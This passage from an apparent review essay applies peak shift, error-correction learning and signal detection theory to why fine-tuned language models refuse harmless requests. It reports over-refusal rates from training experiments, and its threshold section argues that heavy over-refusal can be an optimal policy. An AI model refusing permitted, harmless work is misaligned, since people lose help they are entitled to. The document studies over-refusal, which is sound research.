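$$D(s(x)) = \lVert s^+ - s^- \rVert^2\, x + \text{constant}$$

The squared length is positive whenever the two stimuli differ, so $D$ rises at a constant rate through the S+ and beyond, and never peaks.

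The same algebra applies to a linear classifier, one of the simplest programs for sorting things into two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get the score $w \cdot x + b$. Items with positive scores go in one class and items with negative scores go in the other, with the boundary where the score is zero. Moving a distance $t$ from the boundary in the direction of $w$ changes the score by $t\lVert w \rVert$, so an item twice as far away gets twice the score. Many classifiers convert the score into a probability with an S-shaped function, which flattens near 100% but never decreases.

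With the nine colour cards, whether the gradient has a peak depends on how the input represents each card. Suppose a classifier receives only the card's number and computes the score $2 \times \text{card} - 9$. It gives card 4 (the S−) a 27% probability of bringing food, card 5 (the S+) 73%, card 6 95% and card 9 more than 99.9%. Now suppose the same kind of classifier receives the activity of a row of sensors, each tuned to one shade. Training puts positive weights on sensors near card 5 and negative weights on those near card 4. Card 9 activates neither group much, so its score returns towards the constant $b$, and the gradient has a peak. Both classifiers are linear in their inputs, so the peak comes from the sensors' tuning.

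Colour and sound frequency work like the row of sensors. Changing the wavelength redistributes stimulation without adding to it, so the stimuli follow a curved path through the space, and the overlap with any one of them rises and then falls. Ghirlanda and Enquist simulated this with 50 receptors and the S+ at position 20. An S− at position 35 produced no peak shift. When they moved the S− closer to the S+, the peak shifted, and the shift grew as the distance shrank.

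Responding to loudness is more like the straight line. In 1975, Huff and colleagues trained rats to respond to a noise of either 78 or 87 decibels, with the other noise as the S−. Responding rose from the S− to the S+ and kept rising beyond it, whichever was louder. Ghirlanda and Enquist predict the same result even when the S+ and S− have the same total intensity. They propose an experiment with two lamps. The first is dim and the second bright in the S+, and the S− reverses them. Starting from the S+, dimming the first lamp further and brightening the second should steadily increase responding.

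Not every S− shifts the peak, even on a curved dimension. In a 1960 experiment by Jenkins and Harrison, pigeons got food for pecking during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence. Silence overlaps equally with every tone, so subtracting its effect lowers the whole curve without moving the peak. The pigeons' gradient was centred on the training tone, as predicted. This fits the finding that peak shift requires the S+ and S− to share a dimension.

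The formula also predicts a mirror image of peak shift, in which the weakest response is to a stimulus beyond the S−, on the side away from the S+. Ordinary experiments don't reveal this because pigeons hardly respond to anything in that region. To get around this, Guttman in 1965 first rewarded six pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, which raised responding across the whole range. He then trained them to discriminate between 550 and 560 nm. The average response curve had a clear minimum beyond the S−.

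The account doesn't explain why animals show ordinary peaked gradients for tilted lines. Lines at different angles all cross in the middle, so their overlap on the retina doesn't reflect the difference in angle. In this form, the account also cannot explain how an animal learns to respond to A or to B but not to both together. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the overlap rule applies to the output of some earlier processing, but they warn that researchers who are free to choose this processing can build in the answer they want.

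The same warning applies to language models. Their "receptors" would be internal activations several steps removed from the words, and nobody knows in advance whether these activations follow a straight or curved path as requests become more harmful. But researchers can record the activations and so measure the path without using refusals to define it.

### A moving point of comparison

Adaptation-level theory, Thomas's explanation for shifts towards the S−, holds that learners compare each stimulus with the average so far. It also explains ordinary peak shift, without any inhibition. If card 5 is the S+ and card 4 is the S− in the colour-card example, the average during training is 4.5, so the bird learns to peck at cards half a step bluer than average. A test with all nine cards moves the average towards 5, so the peak moves towards 5.5, between cards 5 and 6.

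The theory gives exact predictions. In the experiment in *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, students saw durations 8 and 10 of a series of 11 in 32 training trials, and then all 11 durations in 66 test trials. The average stimulus over both phases was

$$\frac{32 \times 9 + 66 \times 6}{98} = 6.98$$

The predicted peak was 5.98 for students who had learned to respond to duration 8, one step below the training average, and 7.98 for students who had learned to respond to duration 10. Their responses averaged 6.75 and 9.09, respectively. Both averages shifted in the predicted direction, but less than predicted, and part of the shift may only reflect the lopsided test range.

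Spence's theory predicts a shift in the opposite direction for duration 10, because the S− was below it. Shifts towards the S−, which Thomas and colleagues had already found with lights, are the best evidence for adaptation-level theory. But adaptation-level theory wrongly predicts the effect of distance. If the test is centred on the S+ and long enough to dominate the average, the peak should move by half the distance between the S+ and the S−, so a more distant S− should produce a larger shift. For Hanson's pigeons, the predicted shifts are 2.5 nm with the S− at 555 nm and 20 nm with the S− at 590 nm, but the birds showed the larger shift with the closer S−.

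The human experiment by Lee and colleagues fits adaptation-level theory somewhat better, because peak shift was more apparent after easier discriminations. But with an S− six steps away, the theory predicts a shift approaching three steps, and the estimated shift for people with peaked curves was about half a step.

Whether this explanation applies to a language model depends on how researchers run the test. Ordinarily, the model's weights don't change while people use it, and it has no record of requests from other conversations. If researchers send each test request in a new conversation, the model therefore has no running average to update. A series of requests in one conversation could, in principle, change the comparison.

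### Small networks on the animals' tasks

Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, tested whether multilayer perceptrons behave like animals when trained on the same tasks. In these networks, each layer of simple units computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The trained networks reproduced ordinary generalization, peak shift and the effects of intensity, although nobody had programmed in two gradients or a rule for combining them. This shows that error-driven learning with overlapping inputs is enough to produce the effects, but not that animals produce them in the same way.

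Networks can also produce the change from a peaked to a monotonic gradient that Livesey and McLaren attributed to people discovering a rule. In *Modelling Dual-Processes in a Connectionist Network*, Johnson and McLaren simulated both curves with a single network by giving it an adjustable attention setting and more realistic input activity. They did not rule out that people use rules, but a rising curve in a language model would be weaker evidence of a rule if a small network without one can also produce it.

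Training history is a harder test, because two learners can respond identically to the training stimuli but differently to new ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2010) call this path dependence. Their model combines Blough's learning rule with input patterns based on what is known about the senses. In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007) report that the model reproduced the effect of errorless training on peak shift, the effect of testing without rewards, and the central tendency effect, in which the range of test stimuli influences where people and animals respond most. They developed it to account for other findings, so these results are a fairer test than a fit to data they already had in mind.

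The third result is relevant to adaptation-level theory, which explains effects of the test range by saying that the range changes the average with which the learner compares each stimulus. If a network that only adjusts weights can reproduce such an effect, the effect does not require that comparison.

Blough's rule suggests why errorless training might matter. The learner acquires inhibition only by responding too strongly to the S−, so an S− that never draws a response leaves the weights unchanged. However, if training starts from zero weights, includes only the S+ and the S−, and runs to completion, the rule produces the same weights regardless of trial order. Any effect of errorless training must therefore come from stopping early or from other stimuli along the way. A gradual procedure such as Terrace's includes other stimuli because the S− changes during training.

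Training order can have larger effects in networks that learn their own internal features. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach objects in mazes. Most learned to pursue one object in a first stage and another in a second, such as a red cross and then a black ring. After the second stage, the agents kept some preference for features of the first object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature than they otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could significantly change what an agent preferred. These agents were image-processing networks rather than language models, and the experiment had no stimulus dimension on which a peak could shift. But developers also train language models in stages, so the final set of refusal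 examples may not be enough to predict how refusal generalizes.

### From small networks to transformers

Today's language models are mostly transformers, far larger networks built around a mechanism called attention. As the model reads a text, attention lets each word draw on information from earlier words. Each earlier word has a "key", which determines when to retrieve it, and a "value", which is the information retrieved. Training forms lasting associations by changing the model's weights, while attention lets the model form temporary associations from the prompt, which disappear when the conversation ends.

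Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, examined the temporary kind. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention that needs less computation, stores associations in a table of numbers that it updates after every word. Qiao showed that the update in one variant, DeltaNet, is exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the key as the stimulus and the value as the outcome. The simplest variant has no error term and just adds each new association to the table.

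Qiao tested the difference with blocking, a standard finding in conditioning. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer surprising. On Qiao's blocking score, 0 means the earlier training made no difference and 1 means it completely prevented learning about the second cue. Small DeltaNet models trained on general association tasks scored 0.084, compared with 0.002 for the simplest variant. The effect was real but far smaller than the 0.942 from the bare equation with idealized inputs.

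The two variants differed more on unrewarded trials, which removed 96% of a learned response in trained one-layer DeltaNet models and none in the simplest variant. Qiao did not test what this implies for peak shift. If an S− with a value of zero cannot reduce any response, as in the simplest variant, it cannot push the peak away either. DeltaNet could in principle produce a peak shift, provided its keys overlapped along a curved dimension, as colours do.

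These results come from settings very different from refusal training. Most large language models use softmax attention, which has no exact equivalent among the conditioning models and showed no blocking in Qiao's main test. Qiao's trained models had one or two layers and learned artificial tasks. The correspondence covers only associations that a model forms while reading a prompt, whereas developers teach refusal mainly by changing the weights.

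Training a model's weights can also resemble Blough's rule. Suppose a developer trains only the last layer of a model to choose between refusing and answering. Let $h$ be the internal activity that a request produces, $p$ the model's current probability of refusing, and $y$ the correct choice (1 for refusing, 0 for answering). Standard training changes the weights in proportion to $(y - p)\,h$, which is again an error multiplied by the input activity. When training changes all the layers, the internal activity also changes, so the comparison is less exact.

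There is an approximation for training that changes the weights only slightly, as fine-tuning often does. The model's score for a request $s$ is then roughly its score before training plus a contribution from each training example:

$$f(s) \approx f_0(s) + \sum_i c_i\,K(s, x_i)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how much a change made for the example $x_i$ carries over to $s$. In the simplest case, examples of refusal have positive coefficients $c_i$ and examples of answering have negative ones, so the sum is a version of Spence's excitation and inhibition. Whether the sum has a displaced peak depends on how $K$ changes along the dimension of interest. The starting score $f_0$ complicates the comparison with animal experiments, because a language model's pretraining includes a lot of text about weapons, whereas a pigeon usually starts with no strong preferences about green lights.

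In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) tested predictions of this approximation on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion weights on rankings of nine sports teams. They trained the models only on neighbours in the ranking, such as the first team beating the second, then tested them on pairs further apart.

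When Cheng and Lippl trained the whole model or only its last layer, accuracy on the new pairs improved with the distance between the teams. Humans and other animals show the same distance effect. In the kernel theory, the model learns a number for each team and compares the two numbers, so teams further apart are easier to distinguish. The pattern was different when they trained the whole model on rankings of poker hands, possibly because the models had already learned something about poker.

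This is not a test of peak shift. All the teams appeared in training and only the pairings were new, so there was no stimulus beyond the S+. The theory also treats all the teams as equally dissimilar, so there is no similarity gradient along which a peak could move. The distance effect is closer to a monotonic gradient, since performance improves as the difference grows.

In a second experiment, closer to the problem of correcting a model, Cheng and Lippl added one exception to the ranking, in which the sixth team beat the fourth. The theory predicted that a strong penalty on weight changes would make the model wrongly favour the seventh team over the third, though neither team was in the exception. When they trained only the last layer and increased the penalty, accuracy on that pair did fall below chance. Accuracy also fell for pairs on one side of the exception, but stayed at or above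 chance. A single counterexample can therefore reverse a model's answers to questions outside its training data without a displaced peak.

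## What peak shift and rival explanations predict about refusals

### Peak shift on a scale of harm

If refusing is the response, the harmful training requests are the S+ and the harmless ones are the S−. The predictions are deduced from this mapping and are not empirical findings.

On a scale of real harm, peak shift moves the strongest refusals away from the balloon question and towards requests more harmful than those in training. The calculations with Blough's model showed that the S− also weakens the response between the two training stimuli, where borderline harmless requests lie. Peak shift therefore predicts fewer refusals of borderline requests than training on refusals alone would produce.

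Peak shift looks more promising as an explanation of over-refusal if answering counts as the response. The harmless requests are then the S+, and the model's tendency to answer is strongest for requests even more innocuous than those in training and weaker near the boundary. But the same training also weakens the tendency to refuse near the boundary. If the harmless and harmful examples carry equal weight, the two effects cancel halfway between them, so over-refusal there requires some other factor that makes refusing more likely.

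### Peak shift on a scale of alarming wording

The hypothesis is strongest if the model has learned a scale of alarming wording instead of harm. A model could learn such a scale because harmful requests tend to contain more violent or criminal words than harmless ones. A harmless question about zombie processes can then lie beyond the S+, where peak shift strengthens the response. In Blough's model, the response to a stimulus one width beyond the S+ is 0.61 after training on the S+ alone, and 0.83 if training also includes an S− one width away on the other side of the S+.

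Harmless training examples would therefore make the model refuse mildly worded borderline requests less often and alarmingly worded ones more often, even though both kinds are harmless. The increase in refusals would be a distinctive sign of peak shift, because neither simple spread nor a general readiness to refuse predicts it.

There is good evidence that a request's wording affects whether models refuse it, separately from what it asks for. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that models refused and replaced one alarming word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rates by at most 2 points.

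Zhang and colleagues also built a scale of alarming wording. They added words such as "bomb" or "garden" to the end of prompts and recorded the model's internal activity just before it replied. The average difference in activity between harm words and neutral words gave a direction, which they used to rank 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They then took eight groups of words from across the ranking and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% lowered the refusal rate by about 17 percentage points, words from the top 1% raised it by about 37, and the rate rose from each group to the next. The seven other models, each with its own ranking, showed a similar rise with a few steps out of order.

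These results look more like a monotonic gradient than a peak. Alarming vocabulary may work like loudness and other intensity dimensions, on which Ghirlanda and Enquist often found no peak.

But the experiment could easily have missed a peak, because it ranked words by how strongly the model reacts to them. A word so extreme that the model reacted less would rank lower. People's ratings of how alarming the words are would provide an independent scale. A test for peak shift would also need to locate the training requests on that scale, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. They also note that their experiments do not show that safety training created the sensitivity.

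### Spread without near negatives, and incidental cues

Refusal can spread widely when the training data lacks near negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Recipes and arithmetic problems are too unlike a question about blowing up a house to limit how far refusal spreads from it. In Blough's model, an S− three widths from the S+ barely changes the response to a stimulus one width from the S+, which stays at about 0.6. An S− at that stimulus brings the response to zero. On this account, a model refuses a question about blowing up a balloon because it has never learned to answer anything like it, and a few balloon questions in training should help more than thousands of recipes.

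A related explanation is that the model learns to associate refusal with incidental cues. Xue and colleagues argue for this from their data on phrases that harmful and harmless requests share. Such a cue can trigger refusal even in a request that is otherwise quite different from the training requests, whereas the spread of refusal depends on a request's overall resemblance to them.

The error-correction rule shows how this could happen. Suppose every harmful training request contains both a harmful cue, such as a mention of fraud, and an incidental one, such as "create a video", while the harmless examples contain neither. If both cues start with zero weight and are equally prominent, each ends up with a weight of 0.5, and together they produce the correct response of 1. A harmless request to create a video then gets a response of 0.5. If training adds harmless requests to create videos,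 the incidental cue's weight falls to 0 and the harmful cue's rises to 1.

Cue learning can also produce what looks like peak shift, without any S−, because cue weights add up. If a model learns a weight of 0.5 for each of three incidental cues, each from a different harmful request, then a harmless request that combines all three produces a response of 1.5. That is stronger than the response to any of the harmful requests. So if a model refuses a harmless request more firmly than harmful ones, that doesn't establish peak shift unless a comparison model trained only on refusals lacks the effect.

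On this account, near negatives can even increase some refusals. Suppose the cue for harm is just the word "kill". Training on harmless requests to create videos shifts weight from "create a video" to "kill", which makes the model more likely to refuse a question about killing a computer process. The same error correction produces peak shift on a continuous scale. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether refusals depend on particular words or on a request's position along the scale.

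### A threshold moved by unequal costs

A model might also refuse harmless requests because its training treats answering a harmful request as the worse mistake. Signal detection theory makes this idea precise: it distinguishes between how well a decision-maker can tell two classes apart and how much evidence it needs before responding.

Suppose that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. For both harmless and harmful requests, the amounts form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean for harmful requests is higher by $d'$. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the curves overlap, it will sometimes refuse a harmless request (a false alarm) and sometimes answer a harmful one (a miss).

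A model may be able to tell requests apart even when they overlap. *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* (Lynn, 2005) applies the theory to predators that meet brightly coloured, bad-tasting prey. An inexperienced predator may see clearly that two kinds of prey differ and still be uncertain which to attack. Likewise, a model could represent balloons and houses quite differently without having learned that the difference matters for refusal.

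The best threshold depends on how common the two classes are and how costly the two mistakes are. In the notation of refusal, the rule that *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives for an ideal observer is

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

The model should refuse when the evidence is more than $\beta$ times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. This rule puts the threshold a distance $c$, called the criterion, from the midpoint between the two means. A negative $c$ means the model refuses on weaker evidence.

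Suppose $d'$ is 2 and harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, $\beta$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. The threshold is then one standard deviation above the harmless mean, and the model refuses 16% of harmless requests and answers 16% of harmful ones. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, $\beta$ is 1/9 and $c$ is about −1.1. This puts the threshold slightly below the harmless mean, so the model refuses about 54% of harmless requests. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $d'$.

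| $d'$ | Harmless refused, equal costs | Harmless refused, misses cost 9 times as much | Harmful answered, misses cost 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 0.5% |

On this account, a policy that often over-refuses can be the best one available, given how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it accepted many false positives from its biology classifier. Better discrimination reduces over-refusal even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same.

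The mix of requests affects the best threshold for refusing as much as how bad each kind of error is. If complying with a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, but only one request in ten is harmful, the two ratios cancel exactly and the best policy again refuses 16% of harmless requests. A model that learned its threshold from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples would refuse too much when most of the requests it receives are harmless.

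Developers rarely specify how bad each kind of error is, but the weight $\alpha$ in the usual fine-tuning recipe can have the same effect. If each reply is either a refusal or an answer, and the two sets of examples are the same size, then $\alpha = 0.9$ makes each refusal count nine times as much as each answer. A model that learned the resulting probabilities exactly, and always gave the likelier reply, would have the same threshold as one for which a miss is nine times as bad as a needless refusal.

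There is direct evidence that the threshold can move while discrimination stays about the same, although it comes from prompting models that were already trained. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Making the prompts clearer and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. For a model with those average values, refusals would rise from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones.

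The analysis assumes bell curves of equal width, and the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests per condition. Even so, the criterion shifted consistently enough to make a moved threshold a serious rival explanation to peak shift.

But thresholds can't explain all the differences between models. If models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models, so the models probably also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

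### How signal detection can produce peak shift

Peak shift itself can also be explained by one kind of mistake being worse than another. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, argue that it arises from uncertainty about what stimuli look like, how common they are and what they are worth. Flowers of a rewarding species vary in colour, and some resemble those of an unrewarding species. If landing on the wrong flower is worse for a bee than missing a right one, the best threshold for landing moves away from the unrewarding colour. The threshold may even pass the typical colour of the rewarding flowers, in which case the bee should favour unusual flowers that it is unlikely to confuse with unrewarding ones.

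If landing is the response, the formula puts the threshold past the typical S+ when $\ln\beta$ exceeds $d'^2/2$. At $d' = 2$, $\beta$ must exceed about 7.4. In Lynn's example with predators, the S− makes up three quarters of the prey and the payoffs are balanced, so $\beta$ is only 3. With the same $d'$, the threshold stays about 0.45 standard deviations short of the typical S+.

In Lynn and colleagues' experiment, changing the abundance, colours and rewards of artificial flowers led bumblebees to prefer new colours that carried less risk of a mistake. *Flowers help bees cope with uncertainty* tested the role of uncertainty by adding scent. Bees learned to choose green flowers with sugar water (the S+) over slightly bluer ones (the S−), some of which held salt water. Without scent, the bees landed most often on a new colour on the opposite side of the S+ from the S−. With scent, they landed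 equally often on that colour and on the S+.

Scent also significantly reduced the area shift, although the bees did not prefer the scent that had come with sugar during the test. This fits the idea that scent made them more certain about colour. But scent did not significantly change the effect of discrimination training on landings at the S+, so the evidence that it reduced peak shift is weaker.

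A threshold alone does not explain why responding declines again at extreme colours, because a bee that accepts everything beyond the threshold should accept those too. Responding could decline if the bee also allows for the possibility that a very unusual flower belongs to neither species. The probability that a flower is rewarding then peaks beyond the S+ and falls at the extreme.

In refusal, a false alarm means refusing a harmless request, which developers usually regard as less serious than a miss, answering a harmful one. The threshold therefore moves towards harmless requests, and this theory predicts no peak shift in refusing. It can predict one in answering, where the false alarm is the more serious mistake of answering a harmful request. In the example with $d' = 2$ and misses nine times as serious, $\beta$ for answering is 9. This exceeds 7.4, so the threshold for answering is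 past the typical harmless request and the model refuses more than half of harmless requests.

A model could therefore over-refuse and also show a peak shift in answering, meaning that it would be most likely to answer requests more innocuous than any harmless one in training. Unequal penalties for answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones would explain both the over-refusal and the shift, so finding the shift would not show that it caused the refusals.

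### The ceiling on refusal rates

Refusal rates may hide a peak. Suppose a model refuses the harmful requests it was trained on 99% of the time, slightly more harmful ones 99.9% of the time, and extreme ones 99% of the time. A researcher who samples 20 replies to each request will usually see 20 refusals for all three, so the curve will look flat. This ceiling was a problem in practice when Xue and colleagues trained a model only on refusals ($\alpha = 1$), because it refused between 96% and 100% of harmless rewrites at every level of similarity.

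A better measure is the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. In the example, the log-odds are 4.6, 6.9 and 4.6, so the peak is easy to see. Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate the log-odds by comparing the probability that a reply begins with a refusal to the probability that it begins with an answer. The estimate is approximate because a model may start by declining and then help anyway.

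Correcting the sampled rates does not solve the problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth, like *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), add half a refusal to the count and one to the number of trials, which avoids infinite log-odds when a model refuses every time. But with this correction, 10 refusals out of 10 give log-odds of 3.0 and 100 out of 100 give 5.3, a difference due only to the number of samples. If a researcher tested some requests more often than others, the correction could even create a false peak.

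Researchers can also keep refusal rates away from the ceiling, as Zhang and colleagues did by choosing prompts that the models refused about half the time. A developer could instead stop training early, or use fewer refusal examples, and then test requests at several levels of harm. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* has a suitable kind of test set, with 300 requests across ten topics and five levels of harm, but a real test would also need to control which levels appeared in training.

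A graded measure also helps distinguish a moved threshold from peak shift. In signal detection theory, a request with average evidence $m$ has a refusal probability of $\Phi(m - t)$, where $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ converts standard deviations into probabilities. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the refusal probability gives a score of $m - t$, so lowering the threshold raises every request's score by the same amount. A lower threshold can therefore make a model refuse more without moving the peak.

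### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Adding near negatives to the training data also increases the share of harmless examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the near negatives. A fairer experiment would replace ordinary harmless examples with the same number of near negatives. If over-refusal came only from the threshold, and the model's evidence of harm stayed the same, this replacement would make no difference.

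A separate test is to penalize answers to harmful requests more heavily, for example by increasing $\alpha$. In Blough's model, the relative weight of the examples does not affect the shift if training runs until every response is correct. If training stops early, a higher $\alpha$ leaves less inhibition from the harmless examples and therefore a smaller shift.

Each prediction in the table follows from one explanation taken alone, but several explanations could be true of the same model. The entries for peak shift and spread assume a dimension on which responses can peak. If harm or alarming wording behaves like loudness, refusal could keep rising at the extreme under those explanations too.

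| Explanation | Near negatives replace ordinary harmless examples | Answering harmful requests becomes costlier | Requests more extreme than the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak shift on a scale of harm | Fewer refusals near the boundary; the peak moves further towards severe harm | No change after complete training; a smaller shift if training stops early | Refusal is strongest slightly beyond the harmful training requests, then declines |
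| Peak shift on a scale of alarming wording | Fewer refusals of mildly worded borderline requests; more of harmless requests worded more alarmingly than the S+ | No change after complete training; a smaller shift if training stops early | Refusal is strongest for wording slightly more alarming than the S+, even in harmless requests, then declines |
| Spread of refusal | Fewer refusals of requests like the near negatives, with no increase elsewhere | More refusals of requests similar to the harmful training requests | Refusal weakens with distance from the harmful training requests |
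| Incidental cues | Fewer refusals of requests with cues that the near negatives contain; possibly more where a cue remains only in harmful examples | More refusals of requests that contain the learned cues | Refusal depends on which cues a request contains and how many |
| Moved threshold | No change if the evidence of harm stays the same | More refusals of all requests, by an equal amount in standard deviations | Refusal keeps rising towards certainty |

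## Fine-tuning experiments on refusal

### Refusal training without near negatives

Fine-tuning can produce over-refusal even when most of the training examples are harmless. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 unsafe ones, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 unsafe instructions was enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 questions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as where to shoot a photo. The questions came from an early version of the XSTest benchmark.

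Ordinary instructions still outnumbered unsafe ones by ten to one, so a lack of harmless examples wasn't the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that too few of the training examples resembled the XSTest questions. They also found that the grammatical form of the unsafe examples mattered. A model that had learned to refuse unsafe questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed unsafe instructions more often than a model that had learned to refuse unsafe instructions. Refusal therefore carried over imperfectly from questions to instructions that asked for the same thing.

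Refusal can also spread far beyond the subject of the training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, using no harmless examples. The last column of the table converts each change into standard deviations, because moving the threshold should affect all requests equally on that scale.

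| | Before training | After training | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% | 2.3 |
| Other harmful requests answered safely | 73.7% | 99.9% | 2.4 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 2.0% | 74.0% | 2.7 |

The three changes are about the same size, as expected if the threshold for refusing had moved. If refusal had only spread by resemblance, the political requests should have changed most, since the model was trained only on those. Examples about propaganda are unlikely to have taught the model to react to words like "kill". It probably already did, and the new training reduced the amount of evidence it needed before refusing. The calculation is rough, because each rate averages over very different requests and the middle row counts safe answers, not refusals.

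### Refusal at increasing distance from the training requests

Xue and colleagues measured how refusal spreads from particular training requests. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it.

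GPT-4o then produced three more versions of each rewrite. Level 1 was a paraphrase, level 2 could drop one detail, and level 3 could drop any number. By level 3, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3, which other developers had modified to refuse less. The other was Llama 2, which learned to refuse even after starting its reply with a few words of agreement.

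| | Harmful intent removed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3, refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3, harmless examples added ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 71.4 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2, before training | 22.2 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 61.9 |
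| Llama 2, harmless examples added ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 66.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 31.7 |

Refusals fell as the requests became less like the training requests, so each row for a trained model is a generalization gradient. But these gradients cover only the harmless side of the S+, where spread and peak shift both predict a decline. A displaced peak would be on the other side, among requests more harmful than those in training.

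The shape of the decline is slightly more informative. In Blough's model, a nearby S− makes the gradient steeper on its own side. Llama 3's refusal percentages do fall more steeply with harmless examples, but this is partly a ceiling effect. Between levels 2 and 3, the log-odds of refusal fell from about 5.5 to 3.3 without harmless examples, and only from 0.6 to −0.2 with them. The estimate without harmless examples is imprecise because it depends on about ten answered requests in total, but Llama 2 also had the steeper drop without them. The harmless examples may have been too dissimilar to steepen the gradient, or the lower weight on refusals may have hidden the effect.

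The levels are also an imperfect measure of distance. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 refused 22% of the original rewrites but only 3% of the level 3 versions, so the later versions probably sound more innocent as well as being less similar. The first two Llama 3 figures with harmless examples, 71.4% and 70.6%, differ by about two requests.

### General and matched harmless examples

Xue and colleagues then paired the rewritten requests with helpful answers and used them as harmless training examples. These are near negatives, because they share most of their content with the harmful requests. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning with either 248 of these examples or about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard training dataset. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless requests refused.

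| | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-H (difficult borderline requests) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| JailbreakBench (its harmless requests) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School maths problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

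The 248 matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than the 22,000 general ones, although the model also answered more of the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues say their method brings refusals below the level before training, but in this comparison refusals stayed above that level on every test.

Peak shift, spread and incidental cues all predict that near negatives will reduce refusals near the boundary. If the mix of examples alone set the threshold, we would expect the opposite result here, because the general data contained far more harmless examples and should have made the model more willing to answer.

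The two datasets differ in size as well as similarity, but another comparison comes closer to isolating similarity. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched harmless examples with level 2 and level 3 versions, which were progressively less similar to the harmful examples, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and 60.3%, respectively. Answers to harmful SorryBench requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%.

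After training on general examples, the model refused maths problems more often than everyday requests, even though maths problems don't resemble requests to commit crimes. This looks more like a general readiness to refuse, or a problem with the training run, than like spread or peak shift. Qwen2.5, another uncensored model, refused only 30.4% of the maths problems after the same kind of training.

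Reinforcement learning gave a clearer pattern, and refusal stayed much closer to the boundary, as spread predicts. With the general examples, Llama 3 refused none of the maths problems but 98.5% of the OR-Bench-H requests. With the matched examples, it refused 57.1% of the OR-Bench-H requests. However, safety declined more, as the share of harmful SorryBench requests it answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

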